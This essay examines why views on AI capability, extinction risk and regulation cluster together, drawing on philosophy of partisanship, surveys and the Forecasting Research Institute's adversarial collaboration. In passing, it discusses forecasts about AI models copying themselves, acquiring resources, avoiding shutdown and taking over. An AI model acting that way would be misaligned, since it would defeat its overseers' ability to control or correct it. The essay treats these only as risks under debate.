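People can have reason to doubt their own views when those views fit together too well, even if they know of no motive that might bias them. Someone who thinks AI will never outsmart people often also thinks that regulation does more harm than good, that fears about jobs are overblown and that China will win if America slows down. Others take the opposite side on all four. Either side could be right, but these are different questions, so it is worth asking why the answers come as a set.

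### The odds against being right about everything

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi asks this question about American politics. He lists nine disputed claims, on subjects such as abortion, climate, guns and the minimum wage. Most seem unrelated, since accepting one doesn't commit anyone to a view on another. Yet in a survey of 406 people, those who wanted a higher minimum wage also tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans. The correlation was 0.44, about as strong as that between height and weight among male students. A single scale, running roughly from left to right, accounted for 44% of the variation in all nine answers.

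Joshi compares this with a hard physics quiz. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while everyone else's would scatter, because people who don't know the answers would guess rather than settle on the same wrong ones. Political views, however, form two clusters. A partisan who claims to be right on every disputed question must therefore think the other side is wrong on every one, which is much worse than chance. Joshi calls such a group "anti-reliable" and looks for what could cause this. He finds no large difference between left and right in intelligence or logical reasoning. The best candidate he finds is a difference in moral instincts, but he doubts the questionnaires that measure it. He thinks it more plausible that neither side is right about everything and that partisans on both sides hold some of their views for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

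Even a well-informed person who has an 80% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of being right on all ten. On average, they will get two wrong. If they agree with their party on all ten, they should expect the party to be wrong on at least one, though they can't tell which.

In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden replies that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. Suppose 1,000 people answer the ten questions independently, each with an 80% chance of getting any given question right. About 107 of them will get everything right. About 27 will be wrong only about guns, and the same number will be wrong only about any other single question. The completely correct set of answers is therefore the most popular, and people who think for themselves will cluster around it. Other clusters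 can form when people copy all their answers from an opinion leader.

Hedden also denies that the people in a mistaken cluster must be anti-reliable. The two American parties agree on a huge number of questions, such as whether slavery should be illegal, but people don't count these because they don't argue about them. If a leader answers 50 questions and gets 10 wrong, the leader's followers will seem wrong about everything to a group that got all 50 right, because the two groups argue only about those 10.

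This reply supports partisans less than it first appears to. Someone who knows only that there are two clusters, and that they belong to one of them, has about an even chance of being in the correct one. That is far better than 11%, but Hedden accepts that their confidence in each disputed answer should then fall from 80%, in the example, to around 50%. To be more confident, they need evidence about the questions themselves or some reason to think they reached their views independently. In a model with two clusters, a person who remembers adopting every opinion from the same podcast should think the other cluster is more likely to be correct.

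People can also end up with bundled views by deciding sensibly whom to trust. In *Interthematic Polarization*, Finnur Dellsén argues that someone with misleading evidence about climate change is at least slightly more likely to have misleading evidence about vaccines, since both may well come from the same sources. Others can therefore reasonably give that person's opinion on vaccines less weight. If everyone does this, people who first disagreed about one subject will come to disagree about several, even though each has reasoned well. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly argues that people may trust their own party because they think it is more likely to be right, rather than out of loyalty. In the dispute over AI, someone who thinks sceptics badly underestimated the technology has some reason to doubt what they say about regulation.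 That reason is fairly weak, because forecasting what AI models can do and forecasting the effects of a law are different skills.

### When every consideration favours the same policy

It can also be suspicious when a single policy seems best for several different purposes. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how people choose charities, calls this "suspicious convergence". He imagines a man who argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his listener turns out to care more about human welfare, the man says the opera is best for that too. It might be, but the best option for one purpose is seldom the best for another, just as the tennis player with the fastest serve is seldom the best player.

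Opponents of AI regulation can treat every consideration as favouring their side, arguing that light rules bring faster cures, protect small companies, keep America ahead of China, preserve free speech and make AI safer. Supporters can do the same, arguing that strict rules prevent catastrophe, save jobs, break up monopolies, protect artists and even speed up innovation because the public will trust the products. If five considerations were unrelated, and each was equally likely to favour or oppose a policy, all five would point the same way only one time in 16.

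Convergence does not show that a policy is wrong, and people who make smaller claims for a policy avoid the problem. A rule could plausibly make AI safer, reduce fraud a little and delay some useful medicines. Lewis suggests watching what people do when they change their minds about something important. Suppose a campaigner against big technology companies becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone. If she keeps recommending exactly the same policies, with extinction as an additional reason, she may have chosen the policies before her reasons for them.

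### When a regulation is worth having

A simple rule shows which beliefs a view on regulation depends on. A regulation is worth having if

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm it prevents > cost of the regulation.

The downsides of the regulation include the money spent complying and everything else people lose because of it, such as delayed drugs and companies that never start.

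People who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about regulation, and people who disagree about the danger can support the same rule. Suppose an AI-aided attack on hospitals and power grids would do $500 billion of damage, and two people both put the chance of one in the next decade at 10%, for an expected loss of $50 billion. A proposed licensing system would cost $5 billion. One of them trusts the regulator and thinks licensing would prevent 30% of the harm, or $15 billion, which makes it worth the cost. The other expects attackers to use unlicensed models from abroad and thinks it would prevent only 4%, or $2 billion, which doesn't. Now suppose two other people put the chance of an attack at 20% and 1%, and are considering a duty to report serious incidents that would cost $0.2 billion and prevent 10% of the harm. The duty is worth the cost on either estimate, because it would prevent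 $10 billion of expected damage on the first and $0.5 billion on the second.

| Proposal | Person | Chance of attack | Share prevented | Expected saving | Cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Trusts the regulator | 10% | 30% | $15 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Licensing | Doubts the regulator | 10% | 4% | $2 billion | $5 billion | No |
| Incident reports | Worried | 20% | 10% | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
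| Incident reports | Unworried | 1% | 10% | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |

The first two people agree about the risk and disagree about the law, and the other two do the reverse. So how worried someone is does not determine which rules they should support.

A regulation can also increase the risk from AI, for example if it holds back careful developers while reckless ones catch up. The people who fear AI most then have the most reason to oppose the regulation. Amodei's argument against stopping AI development altogether is partly of this kind.

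Extinction would be so harmful that the cost of a rule to prevent it can seem irrelevant, but nobody can estimate a rule's effect on that risk precisely enough to calculate the benefit. If a rule removed one hundredth of a 0.1% chance of extinction, it would save 80,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. But multiplying by 8 billion mostly magnifies a guess, because someone who guesses that the rule removes a hundredth of the risk could easily be wrong about whether it reduces the risk at all.

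### How separate are the questions about AI?

Joshi's argument is strongest when there are many unrelated questions, but the questions about AI are fewer and more closely connected. How capable AI becomes affects whether it could escape control and cause human extinction, because weak AI could not. If the four questions about capability, harm, the benefits of regulation and its downsides were equivalent to three independent questions, someone who was 80% reliable on each would be right about all three 51% of the time. Joshi exempts libertarians and Marxists from his challenge because they can plausibly derive their positions from one core principle.

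The connection between views on capability and views on regulation is weaker. Someone who expects very powerful AI should expect it to do more damage if it goes wrong, but also more good if it goes right. Regulation could therefore prevent more harm, but any delay it caused would also sacrifice more benefit. How well a government could write or enforce a law is a separate question.

Views can also come together because they share an assumption. Joshi describes an engineer who plans a moon landing with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity, which makes all the later calculations wrong. In debates about AI, such assumptions include the belief that engineers usually have time to fix new technologies and the belief that governments usually make things worse. The two groups in Field's survey, who saw AI as a controllable tool or as something closer to an agent, may also differ in a basic assumption.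 When views share an assumption, holding them together is weaker evidence of loyalty, but a mistake in that assumption can undermine them all.

The more views a bundle contains, the harder it is to explain by logical links between them. How much water data centres use has almost no bearing on whether an AI system would resist being switched off, and neither helps settle whether training on copyrighted books is fair. If people's answers to all three questions are correlated, shared sources or group loyalty is a more likely explanation than logic.

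Among the public, views on AI regulation seem to follow beliefs about risk more than party politics. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in which people chose between possible systems of regulation, found that more worried respondents much more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Their worry made less difference to whether they wanted government or industry to regulate, or whether the rules should be national or international. That is roughly what the rule predicts, since fear of a harm is a reason to want less of it but doesn't show who could best prevent it. Left-right ideology was a weak predictor throughout.

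*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) maps how people's answers about AI and EU regulation depend on one another. Among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, political orientation played a prominent role, and their various worries were tightly connected. Among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, support for regulation depended more on what they thought of the policies. A weak average effect of ideology could therefore hide a stronger one among people worried about AI. The analysis can't show causation, so politics may have shaped these people's worries, or their worries may have made AI a political subject for them.

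Experiments can show whether beliefs about AI shape views on policy or the reverse. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Information about the facts changed people's views on policy, which is how the two should become linked when people reason well.

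### Disbelieving a problem because of its remedy

Conversely, people may doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it, as Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay argue in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, reported by IFLScience, Republicans read about climate change together with a possible solution. When the solution was taxation or government regulation, 22% accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expect, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market. The remedy has no bearing on how fast the planet is warming. As Campbell put it in Duke Today (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Campbell and Kay found similar scepticism on the left when they asked supporters of gun control about crime.

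The 33-point difference is probably too large to rely on. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Campbell and Kay, tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026). Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The study covered many kinds of message, so its results aren't specific to solution aversion, but they suggest that short texts seldom change beliefs much.

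Part of the effect could also have an innocent explanation. A Republican who reads a call for new taxes may infer that a political opponent wrote it, and so trust its claims about the climate less. Dellsén's argument implies that this distrust could be reasonable. The experiment shows that the remedy changed what people said they believed, but it doesn't separate dislike of the remedy from distrust of the person proposing it.

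Solution aversion would be easy to test on AI. Researchers could give opponents of regulation a report on the Hugging Face attack that recommends government licences in half the copies, and private insurance and better defensive software in the other half. If readers of the second version found the danger more credible, the proposed remedy would be influencing their belief in the danger. The same test would work on people who distrust technology companies, if one version recommended that government leave safety to the companies' own experts. The nearest evidence suggests a modest effect. Hemesath and Tepe asked people in Germany to interpret tables about AI's performance, and participants' views on regulation distorted their answers much less than their general feelings about AI did.

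### Testing an accelerationist bundle and a case for a halt

We can better understand why someone's views come bundled by asking whether they would support a different policy if they gave up one of their factual beliefs, and whether they would still hold that belief if someone offered a remedy they liked.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* claims that AI training is fairly predictable and that engineers will have time to fix faults. The founders of Mechanize base their opposition to drastic limits largely on these two claims. Neither claim is about a remedy, and a reader could accept both and still want governments to pay for more safety research, so the claims themselves don't suggest solution aversion. The founders' forecasts also imply that delay would sacrifice a great deal of economic output. If the economy doubled every year, starting that growth a year later would leave the economy at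 half the size it would otherwise have been, for as long as the growth lasted. Anyone who believes this and thinks catastrophe unlikely will oppose a halt even without any group loyalty.

The critic at the Cosmos Institute reads the founders as also assuming that people cannot steer technology. If so, a halt would be futile however dangerous AI was, and the founders could lose the whole argument about safety without changing their policy. This part of the bundle is more suspect, because nothing about how AI training works supports the assumption and it favours the same conclusion as their other views. It is also in some tension with their confidence that engineers will correct AI's faults, though fixing a product is easier than stopping everyone from inventing it. However, the founders also estimate that full automation will not arrive until 2045 or later, which is inconvenient for a start-up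 that wants investors to pay for it now.

Yudkowsky and Soares's views fit together just as closely. They think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that engineers would get only one try at making it safe. If they came to believe that engineers could learn from failures, they would lose much of their reason for preferring a halt to careful development. Yudkowsky's past also counts against solution aversion, since his worry about safety was unwelcome when he was trying to build advanced AI quickly. But that was in 2001, and his reputation and salary now depend on that worry.

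The treaty is the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's bundle of views. Their arguments about training could all be correct and an international halt could still fail, because detecting and stopping secret AI projects depends on politics and computer chips. Their book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and if that is true, a treaty that every country but one obeyed might not save anybody. They could reply that inspectors might catch a violation before anyone finished building the system, and that even a temporary halt would buy time for research. These are good replies, but they rely on repeated chances to notice and correct mistakes, which Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers will not have. To be consistent, MIRI should examine hopeful claims about treaties as strictly as it examines hopeful claims about AI safety.

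### People who mix their views

Several people in the debate combine views that don't usually go together. Bender and Hanna expect much less from AI than the companies promise, but want more regulation. The harms they care about are smaller than extinction but already happening, so in terms of the rule, their probability is close to 100%. The Mechanize founders expect a great deal from AI and want few limits on it.

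Narayanan expects AI to spread slowly but would still regulate fully autonomous self-improvement, the development most likely to prove him wrong. Sacks dismisses the fear of AI but wants the companies to slow down. Even Pinker wants AI regulated, according to Robbins.

These combinations show that a view on AI's future doesn't commit anyone to a particular view on regulation. They are weaker evidence that the people who hold them think more carefully than others. Joshi imagines a man, Bill, who forms his political opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative views and five liberal ones. Bill can't be accused of following a party, but he has no good reason for any of his beliefs. Joshi suggests that partisans become less confident, or read sources their own side doesn't recommend and see whether any of their views change. He doesn't advise them to swap a few of their opinions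 for the other side's.

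## Why do the two sides so rarely change each other's minds?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI come closer together when they study the other side's case. It paid 22 people with opposing views on AI and extinction to examine each other's reasons for eight weeks. They finished almost as far apart as they started, which suggests that they didn't disagree only because they had read different things.

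An earlier attempt had the same result. In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side moved the other much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Some readers objected that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, and that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI. The 2023 project was partly a response to these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project in full, and a later article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis.

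### Eight weeks of organised argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

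The organisers found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, and through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. The concerned participants were therefore people whom a committed funder and its circle thought would argue the case well, and they may not be typical of worried experts. The organisers also picked both groups because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the initial gap between them is not a finding.

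The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

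At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest among the concerned (2.4%).

Even this small movement had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which is not reassuring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

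The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A looser definition brought the groups only slightly closer. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

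Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed more fundamentally about how to make predictions.

Misunderstanding explains little of the two sides' failure to persuade each other. When the project ended, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched their opponents' own. The concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is hard and that the case for doom rests on theory, while the sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why competition might make AI companies careless. Ignorance of the arguments therefore cannot be why these sceptics were unmoved, though it may explain some other experts' doubts. Some participants still felt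 that the other group had misunderstood them, and people may be able to summarise an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing.

### How the organisers measured a crux

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, the organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Together they came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 questions, nearly all about events before 2030, and spent longer on four.

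For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers could then work out how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen, because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of their estimates for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

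The organisers used these numbers to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. They also calculated its "value of discrimination", which is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. A question can have a high value of information for someone even if the answer moves their estimate further from their opponent's.

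The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Here are the forecasts of two participants, under the names the organisers gave them:

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Chance of catastrophe now | If METR finds them | If it does not |
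|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will move closer only if METR doesn't find them. Their combined forecasts put the chance of the finding at about 22%, so the expected gap between them is a little under 22 points, roughly one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, put the reduction at about 5%.

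If METR found such abilities, the median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance of happening. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because it examined what agents did in one incident, while the crux is whether METR finds three particular abilities.

The reduction was only 5% partly because of arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence of closed minds than it may seem. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. More generally, if both sides expected the same event to bring them together, they would mostly agree already.

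The numbers are also unreliable, because people seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if there were two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate was 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any such events. Concerned participants had also said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, but several then lowered their estimates because of policy.

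### The same technology on different timetables

The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. Both expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, which the organisers defined as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics thought this slightly more likely (90%) than the concerned did (88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

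The sceptics gave several reasons for the extra four centuries. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. Societies might also choose not to use the technology. The median sceptic saw about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

When the organisers asked about a thousand years instead of the rest of this century, and counted any of several terrible outcomes (extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being), the groups nearly agreed on the total:

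| Median chance of a terrible outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns do not add up exactly.) A group that gives AI a 30% chance of eventually ruining the world has not dismissed the danger. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance.

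The groups also reasoned differently about anything unfamiliar. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict the end of a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it extraordinary to expect that species to survive alongside something cleverer.

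A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. This can lead equally uncertain people to opposite conclusions. Suppose two people each name five steps and, having no idea how likely each one is, give it a 50% chance. The sceptic gets a 3% chance of extinction (0.5^5), while the concerned person gets a 3% chance of survival, and so a 97% chance of extinction.

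### What people disagree about in public

Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the organisers chose them carefully. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger set of arguments, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated ones. They then paired each optimistic argument about extinction with each pessimistic one and looked for points where the two contradicted each other.

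There were 7,526 pairs with incompatible conclusions. The models sorted the disagreements by type and set aside those that would disappear if a more basic one were settled. Definitions make up the small remainder in each column:

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
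| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disputes about extinction are mostly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and many good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves and thinks people will get no second chance. In the podcast's discussions of AI companions, speakers argued more about values, such as whether a friendship with a machine is worth having. That part of the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

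The method is limited because most of the paired guests never spoke to each other, and guests on one technology podcast are not typical of the public. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but that test covered only how the models extracted arguments, which is easier than judging why two arguments conflict. The result does agree with the collaboration, where people had weeks to find the source of their disagreement and found that they differed mostly in what they expected to happen rather than in what they wanted.

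Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said in public, not why they said it, so their findings don't show that motives play little part. Kunda found that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can build a respectable case for it. That is much easier with a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist yet than with a fact anyone can look up. If motives did distort the debate, we would expect to see it mainly in arguments about forecasts and causes.

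### Newcomers and veterans

People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. A 13-minute talk was followed by a longer conversation, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and then by audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave immediately before and after the event.

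The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried and two became less worried.

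The audience was friendly, with an average estimate of 50% before the event began. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted even a week. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just been persuaded might have decided they had known very little before.

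The survey measured familiarity, which is easy to mistake for commitment. People who had heard the arguments before might have resisted them because they had a position to defend, or they might have had nothing left to learn. A talk that repeats what someone has already read should have little effect, like the news source's second report of harm in the earlier example. People's estimates before the event did not predict who would change them, which is slight evidence against the idea that the most committed people resisted changing their minds.

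By the same reasoning, long debates between veterans should change few minds. The sceptics in the collaboration had already been through the 2022 tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants learned little about the future of AI from talking to each other, so they had little reason to change their views.

### Peers, labels and parties

The collaboration also produced evidence of how much people rely on their own side. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put it at 5% or more. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates.

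Each group cared much less about the other's experts than about its own. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would make no difference to them. "They seem to think very differently to me", one explained. A change of heart among those researchers was one of the events most likely to affect the concerned group, but the organisers also expected this question to widen the disagreement most.

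This could be loyalty, or fear of being the only one in the group to defect. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants were treating their peers as a source of information, reasoning that if people whose judgment they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. They did not design the study to separate the two explanations.

Labels make it harder to see where people agree. Blake objected to being called a sceptic and claimed to be "risk concerned", but with a lower estimate of the risk. Insults probably do more damage, since Kim found that hostility made people less open to unwelcome information. The collaboration had moderators, who stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. The posts about a "doomer cult" that multiplied in September 2026 and the open letters between Pinker and Alexander had no moderators.

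Ridicule may also keep people from taking those who worry about AI seriously. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking, at a bookshop talk by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx, why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. One incident proves little, but anyone there who privately worried about extinction had just learned that they might be laughed at for saying so.

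Wennerberg attributes some of this to how people who worry about AI talk. Safety researchers discuss the possible death of everyone in the tone of a technical report, and most people assume that nobody who believed such a thing could be so calm. Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates clearly believe it, but they seem a little mad. People who expect catastrophe therefore sound either insincere or unhinged, and neither is persuasive. The argument is unfair to the researchers, since doctors also discuss death calmly, but it may well describe how strangers hear them.

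Party loyalty could make this worse. In 2020, 85% of US Democrats and 39% of Republicans called protecting the environment a top priority. Both groups in the collaboration gave a 20% chance that opinion on AI would be split at least two to one between the parties by 2030. By 2026 there were signs that opinion was dividing along party lines. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence while Trump's adviser called the fear a panic, and the rival super PACs fought over regulation in the midterms.

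But voters and writers have not divided neatly into left and right over AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey experiment, found that left-right ideology predicted views on regulation only weakly. Marx, on the left, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that helps companies sell their products. Gregory Conti, a conservative writer whom Wennerberg cites, wants to shut AI down altogether. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes that are now about forecasts could become disputes about identity, which evidence is much less likely to settle.

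### A public change of mind

Prominent people sometimes change their minds. On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI was advancing much faster than he had expected. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

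An actual event persuaded Patel, and it is hard to explain away. The sceptics in the collaboration had asked for this sort of evidence when they said they distrusted theory and wanted demonstrations.

However, Patel changed his mind about how soon AI will become powerful, which someone can do without becoming more worried about extinction. Participants in the collaboration forecast whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned did (20% against 10%). If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried. So the news that changed Patel's forecast so much could leave the disagreement about extinction almost unchanged.

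### What stubbornness reveals about motive

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to make lasting disagreement irrational. He proved that two perfectly rational people must end up with the same estimate if they start with the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates, and know that both are rational. If the theorem applied to disagreements about AI, someone in the collaboration must have been reasoning badly.

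But as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes, the assumption that people start with the same probabilities is doubtful in real disputes. The two groups in the collaboration did not, since one began with the slow pace of history and the other with extinct mammals. They also doubted each other's reasoning, which broke another of the theorem's conditions. Motivated reasoning is one of several ways these conditions can fail.

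People also resist changing their minds in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after working with their opponents on many subjects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and most of the others said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

Observers can also be too quick to blame a motive when people do not change their minds. When an AI system discussed conspiracy believers' particular reasons with them, their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, according to earlier work described in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Many people had assumed that such believers ignore evidence because they want the theories to be true, but at least some had apparently never heard a good answer to their own reasons. The participants in the collaboration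 had heard answers for eight weeks, so this result does not show that better evidence would have changed their minds too.

The small changes in participants' estimates during the project do not suggest motivated reasoning either. People whose careers depend on AI being dangerous have a reason to keep their estimates high, yet every concerned participant who changed their estimate lowered it. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues still list motivated reasoning among the possible reasons why so much discussion had so little effect.

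They also left a way to test for it. In 2023, each participant recorded how much particular future events would change their estimate of the risk. The median sceptic said their estimate would be ten times higher if METR concluded by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned participants said they would be a little less worried if METR had not reached that conclusion by then. Anyone whose estimate doesn't change after the result will need to say what they have learned since 2023 that cancels it out.

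## How much should expertise and past predictions count?

Nobody can check the forecasts from the 2023 collaboration until 2030. But the sceptics who took part also made predictions in the 2022 tournament, and some of those can already be checked. The results show which forecasters better predicted AI's recent progress, but it is harder to say whether those forecasters also deserve more trust on extinction or regulation.

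### What forecasters got right and wrong

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…*, the organisers report how probable each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

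| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so more. The experts had given the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI's progress should therefore favour the experts by nearly four to one on that result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but this is too high because the results all depended on how quickly the same kind of AI model would improve.

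The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

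Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, so a group's median forecast is usually a better guide than the forecast of its most famous member.

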